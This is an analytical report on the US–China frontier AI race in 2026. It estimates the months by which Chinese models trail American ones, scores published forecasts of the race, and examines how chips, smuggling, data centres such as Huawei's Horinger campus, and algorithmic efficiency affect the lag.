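Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but had not finished it by late that month, Reuters reported in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One of Reuters' anonymous sources partly blamed American companies' improved defences against distillation for the delay. The same person said a new American rule on renting chips abroad could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

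Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but it expected the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it lost all its overseas computing capacity. Its next major model, Kimi K4, would then arrive around mid-2027, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*. Moonshot was looking for capacity in Europe and planned to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.ai was less exposed to such a loss because it had partly switched on its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips.

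The next day Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, wrote that Chinese models "may fall behind by up to nine months". The difference between this and Fedasiuk's "matter of weeks" four months earlier does not show that China's position collapsed. Fedasiuk was describing the position two days after a Chinese release, using the evidence most favourable to China, while Ahmed was describing what might happen.

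Time alone would account for most of the difference, because the lag grows until a better Chinese model appears. Interconnects estimated the lag at three to five months on 16 July. Adding the four and a half months to the end of November brings it to about seven to nine months, even with no setbacks in China.

A better Chinese model did appear, however. The main Chinese releases after K3 were these:

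| Date | Developer | Model | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August | Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max | Close to K3, but behind it |
| August | DeepSeek | Upgraded V4 Pro | An update to the April model |
| 14 August | Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | Its smaller Flash version trailed K3 in coding |
| 17 October | DeepSeek | V4.1-Flash-1017 | Overtaken by K3.1 Pro within a week |
| 23 October | Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | The new Chinese leader |
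| 23 November | Z.ai | GLM-5.4 | A stopgap before GLM-5.5 |

The August releases came quickly, as *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* and China Daily's *China's DeepSeek upgrades its V4 Pro model* (2026) recorded, but they didn't advance the Chinese frontier. At the start of September, K3 still led its domestic rivals in the benchmark results that Forkast compared. On one coding test designed to resist memorised answers, it scored 67.5, compared with 63.4 for GLM-5.3-Flash and 56.6 for Qwen3.8. Caixin's *DeepSeek发布新模型 称成为新的最优性价比模型* (2026) reported that the main Chinese developers had gone nearly a month without a new frontier model when DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash-1017.

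Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, on the day the model was released, that it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53. K3 had scored 57 in July, but on an earlier version of the index, so the lower score does not show that K3.1 Pro was worse. Huxiu reported that by December, after Artificial Analysis had switched to harder tests, every Chinese model had dropped out of the top ten.

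A reasonable rough estimate is that China was four to eight months behind in late November, and most estimates for the first half of the year had fallen in the same range. According to EconoTimes, K3.1 Pro had matched a closed American model within 93 days. Adding the 34 days from K3.1 Pro's release to 26 November gives a lag of a little over four months. The lag might well be longer on the ECI, since K3's lag was almost four months longer on that index than on the Artificial Analysis index.

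On the 93-day count, the lag would reach nine months around 22 April 2027 only if no Chinese developer released a better model before then. Even on the delayed schedule, Z.ai might release GLM-5.5 by the end of March. DeepSeek is also working on a successor. TechNode's *DeepSeek V5 identifiers surface in official Harness code repository* (2026) reported that the names of three V5 models had appeared in DeepSeek's public code. A nine-month lag is possible but would require delays at several companies.

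The first of two real changes during the autumn was faster American progress. The best ECI score rose by about 14 points in five months, from about 160 for Fable 5 in June to 174 for Fable 5.2 in November. It had been rising by that much in a year. At 13.8 points a year, the pace scaling01 measured for Moonshot up to July, the company would take about 16 months to go from K3's 155.5 to 174, getting there in November 2027, a year after Fable 5.2. In July, the same kind of projection had Moonshot reaching the estimated level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview 8.6 months after that model's announcement. The projected wait for a Chinese equivalent of the best American model therefore grew by about three months, even though the lag measured by looking back had hardly changed. This projection excludes K3.1 Pro, which may have put Moonshot ahead of its earlier pace.

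The other real change was that Chinese companies were releasing reworked versions of existing models. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) described K3.1 Pro as K3 with further training. Z.ai likewise made GLM-5.4 from an existing model with 750 billion parameters, though it said a new design let the model perform like one three or four times larger. Reworking a model usually takes much less compute than training a new one, so a developer can keep releasing models during a chip shortage, but each round of extra training may yield smaller gains. GLM-5.4 seems to have added little, since the best Chinese score on the Artificial Analysis index rose by only one point between late October and early December.

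The effect of longer intervals between releases depends on how many Chinese companies are near the front. If Moonshot were the only one, and each of its models were four months behind on release day, doubling the interval from six months to twelve would raise the average lag from seven months to ten. With several companies releasing at different times, a delay at one of them matters less. But the American chip rule could slow more than one company at once, which would make the others less able to make up for a delay.

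### Changes of first place among companies

In late February Google had the highest public score on the ECI. By June Anthropic led with Fable 5. OpenAI then took the lead with GPT-6 Astra, which scored 169. On 11 November Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's Fable 5.2, released two days earlier, had set a new record of 174. On 17 November it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied that score. Anthropic's five-point lead lasted about eight days, though a gap of that size would once have represented more than four months of progress.

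Google's results in 2026 show how misleading a mid-year ranking can be. In July, Interconnects ranked Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, seventh in the world, behind Moonshot, SpaceXAI, Z.ai and Meta, and scaling01 thought its trend looked poor. Three months later, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was level with GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. Google's entry in the July ranking was a Flash model, from its lighter and cheaper line, so the ranking partly reflected which models Google had chosen to release by then.

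The choice of index can also decide which company is first. In late October, Anthropic led on Artificial Analysis, with Opus 5.5 five points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-6 Astra held the record on the ECI. A summer forecast that OpenAI would lead in October would have been right on the ECI and wrong on Artificial Analysis, while a forecast that an American company would lead would have been right on both.

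First place among Chinese companies was just as unstable. DeepSeek and Moonshot were level in the spring, Z.ai led in June, and Moonshot led in July and again from late October. Unexpected competitors also got close to the top, including Xiaomi, which is better known for phones and cars. Franzen listed Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro among the models that K3.1 Pro overtook.

### Why the country is easier to call than the company

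In a hypothetical race, three American companies each have a 30 percent chance of being first, and all the Chinese companies together have a 10 percent chance. A forecaster who picks the United States has a 90 percent chance of being right, but one who picks a single American company has a 30 percent chance. Even knowing for certain that an American company would win would raise the chance of picking the right company only to one in three.

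It may seem odd to give three companies equal chances when everyone can see who is ahead today. But a lead that changes hands often soon loses its value as a clue. The ECI lead changed hands at least three times between late February and early November, or about once every three months. Imagine three American companies, and suppose that each month the leader has a one-in-three chance of losing first place, with either rival equally likely to take it. If today's leader has probability p of leading in a given month, its probability for the next month is

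(2/3)p + (1/6)(1 − p) = 1/6 + p/2

The first term is the chance that today's leader is ahead and stays ahead. The second is the chance that a rival is ahead and today's leader retakes first place. If today's leader is certain to be ahead at the start, its probability of leading is 67 percent after one month, 50 percent after two, 42 percent after three and 34 percent after six, which is barely better than picking one of the three at random. Multiplying 34 percent by the 90 percent chance that an American company leads gives 31 percent, close to the 30 percent in the illustration.

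Real companies differ more than this, because one may have more chips or a better method. On scaling01's figures, Anthropic was improving faster than OpenAI up to July. Someone who used that trend to predict that Anthropic would lead the ECI would have been wrong in late October, when OpenAI led, and right on 9 November. On 17 November the prediction would have been impossible to settle, because the two companies were roughly level.

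Forecasting which country will lead is safer than forecasting which company will, because if OpenAI has a bad six months, Anthropic or Google can keep the United States in front. If each of the three had only an even chance of staying ahead of the best Chinese model, and those chances were independent, all three would fall behind only one time in eight (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). The chances aren't fully independent, because the companies work under the same government. When K3 came out, scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were both holding back stronger models because they were unsure what the law would allow them to release.

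Even the country forecast was at times less safe than a 90 percent chance suggests. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 23 October, Opus 5.5 was the only American model above it on the Artificial Analysis index. If Anthropic had postponed Opus 5.5 until November, China would have ranked first that day.

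## How well have forecasts of the race done?

Forecasters who predicted that an American company would still be ahead a year later have been right so far. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) shows that American models led Arena's overall ranking continuously from 2023 to 2026. Forecasters who predicted which company would lead, or how soon Chinese developers would reach a milestone, have done much worse.

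### Scoring a probability

Forecasting platforms often grade probability forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 percent for an event that doesn't happen scores 0.8² = 0.64, while a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens.

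If the true chance of an event is q and a forecaster says p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is zero when p equals q, so forecasters do best by stating what they believe. No forecaster can avoid the second term, which is largest, at 0.25, when the event has a 50% chance of happening. It therefore makes sense to compare Brier scores only on the same questions or on equally hard ones.

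In October 2024 a platform run by the RAND think tank asked whether a Chinese model would reach the top three on Arena within 12 months (RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next 12 months, will a Large Language Model built by…* (2024)). The 88 participants' combined forecast was 27 percent at the end of October and 24 percent in late November, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2024), and 30 percent at the close. DeepSeek's R1 took third place on 23 January 2025, three and a half months after the question opened.

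The crowd's final forecast of 30 percent scores 0.49, worse than a forecast of 50 percent but better than the 1.0 for certainty that nothing would change. One participant's forecast of 4 percent scores 0.92. A single question can't show that the crowd was badly wrong, since events with a 30 percent chance happen three times in ten.

Forecasters did better on Metaculus' *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027?* The 37 participants gave yes an 81 percent chance, and the answer was yes, for a score of 0.04. But American models were still ahead, so "frontier" in that question must have included models that were not the best.

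### Betting on the country and on the company

Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site, regularly asks which organisation will be first on Arena. OpenAI was first when the site opened *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2024) in December 2024, and Google was first when the question closed in November 2025. A forecast that the leading company would stay the same was therefore wrong. The crowd ended with 93 percent on Google, but by then forecasters could look at the current ranking.

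Forecasts made months ahead are a better test. In December 2025, forecasters on Good Judgment Open gave Google a 52 percent chance of being first on 22 May 2026, OpenAI 20 percent, Anthropic 13 percent and all Chinese organisations together 6 percent. On 11 February the site opened a similar question for 29 May. Google was still first, 12 points ahead of xAI, but forecasters that day gave Anthropic a 34 percent chance and Google 29.5 percent. First-day figures are rough, but Anthropic's chances had more than doubled since the December forecast, for a target date only a week later.

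Anthropic had the top-rated model by March. If it was still first on 22 May, the crowd's December forecast had a total squared error of 1.08 across the six possible answers, which is worse than the 0.83 it would have scored by giving every answer the same probability. The same forecast was excellent on the country, since it gave a Chinese organisation a 6 percent chance, for a squared error of less than 0.004.

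Forecasts of which company will lead also change a lot. In January 2026 the Good Judgment Open crowd gave Google a 41 percent chance of first place on 13 November, down from 53 percent a month before, while OpenAI had risen from 9 to 20 percent. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) put Google first on Arena in early October and Anthropic first on the Artificial Analysis index, so Google may have been the right choice. Forecasts are unstable partly because the top models are so close. MUFG's *Global AI LM Rankings in July 2026* (2026) counted dozens of changes in Arena's rankings over three years and found that the margin between first and tenth place was often statistically insignificant.

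In mid-May 2026, prices on the betting site Polymarket implied a 2.3 percent chance that a Chinese model would top Arena by 30 June (Polymarket's *Will a Chinese AI model become #1 by June 30*) and an 8.5 percent chance that one would do so by the end of the year (Polymarket's *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31*). Both work out to between 1 and 1.5 percent per month, although a tie was enough in the June market and isn't in the December one. As of July, no Chinese model had taken and held first place, according to State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*.

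The June market had about $235,000 in trading. Prices are much less informative when little money has been traded. In late July, Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December* listed Google at 12 percent on $1,400 of trading and OpenAI at 9 percent on $194. It also listed three options that nobody had traded: DeepSeek at 2 percent, and two placeholders called "Company B" and "Company D" at 50 percent each.

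### Can anyone beat "seven months behind"?

A forecast that an American company will lead is easy to get right, so a harder standard is a prediction based on Epoch's average lag of seven months. In January 2026, someone who knew only that average could have predicted that Chinese developers would match each new American high seven months after its release.

The table below uses Epoch AI's ECI scores to test this. For each American model that set a new high between August 2025 and February 2026, it lists the first Chinese model to come within one point of it, a gap Epoch treats as a tie. Kimi K3's score of 155.5 is a preliminary estimate by scaling01.

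| American model | ECI score | Released | Match due after seven months | First Chinese match | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 7 August 2025 | 7 March 2026 | Qwen 3.6 Plus, 31 March | 24 days late |
| GPT-5 Pro | 150.5 | 7 October 2025 | 7 May 2026 | GLM-5.1, 7 April | 30 days early |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.4 | 18 November 2025 | 18 June 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max, 19 May | 30 days early |
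| GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.7 | 11 December 2025 | 11 July 2026 | Kimi K3, 16 July | 5 days late |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.9 | 5 February 2026 | 5 September 2026 | Kimi K3, 16 July | 51 days early |

The predicted dates were off by 28 days on average. Chinese developers took about six and a half months to catch up, slightly faster than the no-change forecast predicted.

The table probably makes the forecast look better than it is. Two of the five rows depend on the same uncertain score for K3. The table also leaves out American models that no Chinese model had matched by July, which are the ones most likely to take longer to match. GPT-5.4 Pro was released on 5 March with a score of 157.9, and the forecast date for a Chinese model to match it was 5 October. K3 was more than two points short. After the rapid American progress of the autumn, the next few matches could easily come later than forecast.

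Still, an error of a month is hard to beat. K3 surprised Dario Amodei, who heads a leading laboratory and had not expected such a model before January 2027. The no-change rule, which uses one number, was closer, as it predicted a model with K3's score in early September. However, Amodei may have been thinking of abilities that the ECI measures badly.

### Forecasts by named experts

Most experts publish their forecasts without probabilities. Kevin Xu, founder of the newsletter Interconnected, made an early forecast in the headline *The US-China AI Gap Widens in 2026* (2024). The AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios of AI development, defended its view of China in *Why America Wins*. Each edition of the State of AI Report, Nathan Benaich's yearly review of the field, includes about ten predictions. Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025) listed some of the predictions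 for 2026.

eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) covered leading Chinese researchers' remarks at a conference in Beijing. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examined whether developers with little compute can keep up. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), the writer Dan Wang described a change of mind.

| Who | When | Claim | When it can be checked | Result by early December 2026 |
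|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu | 14 October 2024 | The gap widens in 2026 | End of 2026 | Looked wrong until October, now looks right |
| AI Futures Project | Around spring 2025 | China stays three to six months behind through 2028 | Any time until the end of 2028 | Slightly too short on most measures |
| AI Futures Project | Around spring 2025 | China starts concentrating its compute in 2026 | 2026 to 2027 | Leading start-ups still finding their own chips |
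| State of AI Report | October 2025 | A Chinese laboratory overtakes the American ones on a major leaderboard | October 2026 | Graded a hit, on a ranking for web-page coding |
| Chinese researchers | January 2026 | Less than a 20 percent chance of overtaking in three to five years | 2029 to 2031 | Open |
| Epoch AI | 7 April 2026 | The gap is unlikely to narrow much in two to three years | 2028 to 2029 | Open, but right so far |
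| Dan Wang | 12 November 2026 | China no longer looks better placed in the long run | No date | Cannot be scored |

Whether Xu's forecast of the direction looks right depends on when it is graded. On Epoch's scores, the best American model led by 8.1 points both at the start of January 2026 and in mid-June. K3 then cut the gap to about six points. In August, Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026) reported a Bloomberg analysis that found the American lead narrowing. In September, Chan and Castillo's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that China appeared to be erasing the lead. China Daily's record low of 3 percent followed on 9 October, and anyone grading Xu's forecast that day would have marked it wrong.

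By November the best American score was 174. To keep the gap at eight points, a Chinese developer would have needed a model scoring about 166, more than ten points above K3. The gap on the Artificial Analysis index also grew by half between late October and early December. Xu's prediction of a wider gap now looks right, but the headline didn't specify how much wider or on which measure, so he could claim success with almost any increase.

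The AI Futures Project forecast a range for the size of the gap, with a midpoint of four and a half months. The gap was about six and a half months in the five matches above, so the no-change forecast was closer.

The reasoning behind the number has done worse. The group put the American share of advanced AI chips in 2024 at about 75 percent and the Chinese share at 15, and expected little change through 2027. To explain why China would be only a few months behind with a fifth of America's compute, it predicted that China would pool its chips in a single national project with about 10 percent of the world's compute, while the leading American project would have 15 to 20 percent. It expected the pooling to begin in 2026 and be nearly complete by 2027.

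In November 2026 Moonshot was looking for computing capacity in Europe and Z.ai was switching on its own data centre. A secret national project could exist, but these companies weren't behaving as if they could draw on one. By the group's own argument, the US should have had a lead longer than three to six months if China's AI work was still spread across separate companies. The forecast was nearly right even though the consolidation meant to explain it apparently didn't happen, which is a reason to trust the number less in 2027.

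Some forecasts fail only because they expect events too soon. In 2021 the State of AI Report predicted that within a year Anthropic would establish itself as a "third pole" of AGI research. It graded this a miss in 2022. Four years later, Benaich described the frontier as a race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In 2018 the same report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war by 2019. That was also a miss, but by 2022 Washington was stopping Taiwan's TSMC from selling advanced chips to China. Both predictions got the direction right but would not have helped anyone planning for the next 12 months.

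The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) marked its Chinese leaderboard prediction as correct because Kimi K3 came first on Arena's web-page coding ranking in July, though it added that this was not an overall lead. The prediction failed by the stricter standard in an earlier page from the same publisher, *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, which said that "a narrow subtask win does not clear the bar" and that the result should cover broad ability and survive routine updates to the ranking.

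The generous grade has some merit, because the original prediction mentioned "a major leaderboard" without requiring an overall one, and the Air Street Press summary was looser still. But a reader in October 2025 couldn't have known which standard would apply. Polymarket and Good Judgment Open avoid most of this ambiguity by naming the leaderboard, the time of the check and the rule for ties in advance.

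The grade matters to the report's record for the year, which was two hits, five partial hits and three misses. It would barely change the longer record, since the report has counted 33 hits in 69 predictions since 2018, or 48 percent. That hit rate is a poor measure of skill, because the predictions come without probabilities and a publisher that picks bold claims will miss more often than one that picks safe ones.

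**Some forecasts are too vague or too early to score.** Taken as exactly 20 percent, the Chinese researchers' estimate will score 0.04 if no Chinese company overtakes the Americans by the deadline and 0.64 if one does. Someone will first have to decide what counts as "overtaking" OpenAI or Google DeepMind. One speaker thought that even 20 percent might be highly optimistic. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, disagreed and said the leading company in three to five years could be Chinese, which is hard to prove wrong because "could" fits any outcome. Tang Jie of Z.ai suggested that the gap might already be widening because American companies had many unreleased models, a claim that public scores can't settle.

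Epoch's view has held up for eight months, including a summer when many commentators thought the gap was closing. But people could still disagree about what "much" means. Anyone could check a more specific forecast, such as "a 75 percent chance that the best Chinese model is at least five months behind on the ECI on 7 April 2028". Ahmed's November warning of a lag of "up to nine months" is even vaguer, because it fits any lag from zero to nine months.

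Wang used to think that China was better placed in the long run because compute was its one big weakness, and if it solved that, it would lead in nearly everything else. By November 2026 he had reversed that view, giving more weight to a widening compute gap, Beijing's own restrictions on buying Nvidia chips, entrepreneurs' fear of the state and a weak economy. He put the American lead at six to nine months. During the year in which he changed his mind, most estimates of the lag stayed between four and eight months, so forecasters shouldn't treat a change in expert opinion as evidence that the lag has changed.

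### Explaining an advance and predicting one

Expert surveys have mostly covered other topics or later dates. The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 foreign-policy experts about 2035, and Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* that almost all of them considered the future of frontier capabilities highly uncertain. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on past questions. Its survey of November and December 2025 covered progress in AI, hiring and data centres, and the published highlights include nothing on the US–China gap.

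The panel did underestimate progress on one hard programming benchmark. The median expert expected the best model in 2026 to solve 14 percent of the problems and thought it would take until the end of 2030 to reach 33 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A reader objected that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Such a small test is weak evidence about the size of the jump, but the institute had already found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

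Underestimating AI progress affects forecasts of what each country's models can do more than forecasts of which country leads. If Chinese developers stay seven months behind, a forecaster who underestimates American progress will also underestimate Chinese models seven months later, but will still rank the two countries correctly.

A study of AI models suggests why knowledge of a field may not be enough to forecast it. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) turned 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 into several kinds of question. Some asked whether an advance would happen by a given date. Others described a problem and asked which of four approaches would solve it.

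GPT-5.4 picked the right approach 79 percent of the time for advances that came after its training data ended, compared with 25 percent for guessing. When asked whether an advance would happen, it was right 49 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 57 percent for always answering "no".

Part of that difference comes from the question formats. Each multiple-choice question included the right answer among its four options. When GPT-5.4 had to propose an approach itself, its answers scored only 3.3 out of 10 for similarity to what the scientists did. The yes-or-no questions included altered versions of real findings, so a model had to detect small differences in wording. GPT-5.4 scored about 50 percent on advances from before the end of its training data, hardly better than on later ones, so predicting the future was not its only difficulty. The study tested AI models,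 and human experts may do better.

Even with those limits, the multiple-choice result resembles a common way of writing about the race, which is to explain a success after it happens. After Kimi K3 appeared, it was easy to find plausible reasons for its success, such as its size and Moonshot's ability to put scarce chips into training. Anyone giving those reasons already knew that the model existed and was good, while a forecaster in January had to say whether it would exist by July.

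GPT-5.4 also predicted that advances would become public an average of 9.5 months later than they did. That error is longer than the average lag between American and Chinese models.

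## Do computing power and automated research settle who will lead?

Predicting a seven-month lag worked well in 2026, but the rule doesn't explain why the lag exists, so forecasters can't use it to tell when it will fail. The most common explanation for the lag is the large American advantage in compute. If compute decides who leads, next year's leader depends largely on data centers already under construction.

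### Chips, buildings and power

Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. China has about 18 percent of the chips, but many of them are less powerful. The American share of new compute rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese site yam News, which used the same data. Epoch can track the chips through customs records because nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, a late step in manufacturing.

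China's own chip production is far smaller than America's supply. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent in computing power to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which first shipped in 2022. It expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. By this measure, Huawei's output would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the upper end of Epoch's uncertainty range. Huawei made about half of Chinese chipmakers' domestic sales in 2025, Chan told Congress, so including the other Chinese companies might double that share.

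Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Epoch estimates that only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips will use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Half will use a slower kind of memory, and the rest depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers brought in. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei then had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

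Smuggling makes China's total computing power hard to measure. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, roughly a third of all Chinese compute. Some of the evidence comes from mismatched trade statistics. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

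China has the advantage in electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a vast Chinese expansion of power supply that could help close the gap. But training AI also requires chips, and China seems to be shorter of chips than of data-centre space. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China and 56 gigawatts in the United States. That gives China over 40 percent of the American capacity, but it has only about a seventh of the American AI compute. The comparison is rough, because the capacity figures aren't limited to AI and published estimates for China differ 15-fold.

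### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Epoch's November 2026 study of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), shows how much outsiders can learn about unannounced compute. Cottier and Bye bought satellite images and counted the cooling units on and around each building. A building can use only as much power as its cooling equipment can remove as heat, so they estimated its electrical capacity from the number and size of the units. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Blurred colours on some of the fans indicated that they were turning and so that the buildings were running.

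The researchers then assumed that each building's racks held the Huawei chips that were on sale about four months before it opened. They estimated the capacity of the three buildings already running at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. They found only two other sites in China that were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

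The range is wide, but the schedule is fairly easy to forecast. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the fourth building will open in late December 2026, bringing the site to 104,000 H100-equivalents. Only one more building was under construction in August. Earlier buildings took about two years from the start of shell construction to full operation, so Epoch expects this one to be fully operational in February 2028. Horinger should therefore have about as much compute in the summer of 2027 as in January 2027, unless Huawei replaces the chips.

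Chips also take time to affect the ranking. If installation takes four months and training takes another three, a chip sold in December can't contribute to a finished model before July.

Government decisions can raise or cut the supply of chips without any such construction period, so satellite images can't reveal them in advance. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) calculated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more AI compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. In late November 2026, Nvidia stopped shipping AI chips to four South-East Asian countries after Washington tightened its rules, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

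### A simple model of the lag

Suppose a model's ability depends on effective compute, the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that methods become about six times more efficient each year. Epoch estimates that the compute of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If developers' compute grows at the same rate, the leader's effective compute after t years is

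E(t) = E₀ × (6 × 2.5)^t = E₀ × 15^t

Now give the follower the same methods and a tenth of the compute. It reaches the leader's level of L years ago when 15^L = 10, so

L = ln 10 / (ln 6 + ln 2.5) ≈ 0.85 years

or about ten months. That is three months longer than Epoch's measured average, though within the measured range.

The tenfold gap comes from company spending. Epoch AI reported that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Other assumptions give other lags:

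| Change to the model | Lag |
|---|---|
| None | 10 months |
| Sevenfold compute gap, as in the national totals | 9 months |
| Twentyfold compute gap | 13 months |
| Compute grows 3.3-fold a year | 9 months |
| The follower learns each method three months late | 12 months |
| New methods help the leader 50 percent more | 12 months |
| The follower gets twice as much out of its compute | 7 months |

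Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

Two rows relax the assumption that the countries share methods equally. Companies keep some methods secret, and each month of delay in learning them adds about 20 days to the lag. Methods can also be more useful to whoever has more compute. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a technique that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small training run and fourfold in a very large one. Both corrections lengthen the predicted lag, which makes the measured lag harder to explain.

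A seven-month lag corresponds to an effective gap of 15^(7/12), or about fivefold, so Chinese developers get roughly twice as much from their compute as the model implies. Distillation alone could explain this. Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that distillation narrows the compute gap several-fold, though not by the full factor of ten. Chinese companies may also devote more of their chips to development because they have fewer customers to serve. Part of the difference may come from the tests, since Chinese models tend to do better on the public benchmarks than on private ones. The model can't separate these explanations, and because a factor of two can be explained in so many ways, the model's rough agreement with the data is only weak evidence that compute determines the lag.

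It is more useful for showing how little the lag responds to chips. The lag depends on the logarithm of the compute gap, so halving China's compute would add only about three months. If American compute grew 2.5-fold next year and Chinese compute only doubled, the lag would grow by about one month. Uncertainty about smuggling has a larger effect than that difference in growth. Replacing Epoch's low estimate of smuggled chips with its high one raises China's total by about 80 percent and shortens the predicted lag by two and a half months.

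A big policy change would also affect the lag more than a year of ordinary growth would. Epoch's smuggling estimate implies China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Three million H200s, which have about the same processing power as H100s, would have raised that to five million and cut the predicted lag by four months once the chips were working. So someone who believes compute decides the race should forecast almost no change in the lag over the next year unless a government intervenes.

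### Progress that doesn't come from chips

Outsiders have a reason to doubt forecasts based on chips. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that better algorithms, rather than more compute, accounted for most of the recent growth in model capabilities. He also wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

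The claim about algorithms fits the simple model, in which methods already supply two-thirds of the progress (ln 6 / ln 15). The figure of 10^26 is harder to reconcile with it, because it puts many frontier training runs within reach of Chinese data centres. Horinger's chips can perform about 1.6 × 10^20 operations a second at 8-bit precision, by Epoch's estimate. At 40 percent of that speed, a plausible rate for a large training run, 10^26 operations would take

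10^26 / (0.4 × 1.6 × 10^20) ≈ 1.6 million seconds

or 18 days. At the more usual 16-bit precision it would take about five weeks. No developer is known to have used the whole campus for one model, and getting 100,000 Huawei chips in separate buildings to work together would be difficult. But if Kaplan's figure is right, a shortage of chips for the final training run can't be the main reason Chinese models lag behind most of the Claude models.

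The strongest Claude models may be an exception. The commentator Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that Kaplan said only "most", so these models could have used more than 10^26 operations. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26, and that a larger model Anthropic plans to start training in January 2027 could take 1.5 × 10^27. Under the same assumptions, Horinger would need at least nine months for a run that size, so compute could become a tighter limit during 2027. Nesov's guesses deserve some caution, since Kaplan's statement led him to halve his estimate of the chips behind the Opus 4 models.

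Chinese developers have less compute for experiments than US developers. Researchers try many ideas in smaller runs before they commit to a large one, and Epoch found that experiments account for most of a laboratory's compute spending. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A follower can skip some experiments if it learns which ideas worked, but MiniMax and Z.ai still used much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so copying has not removed their need to experiment.

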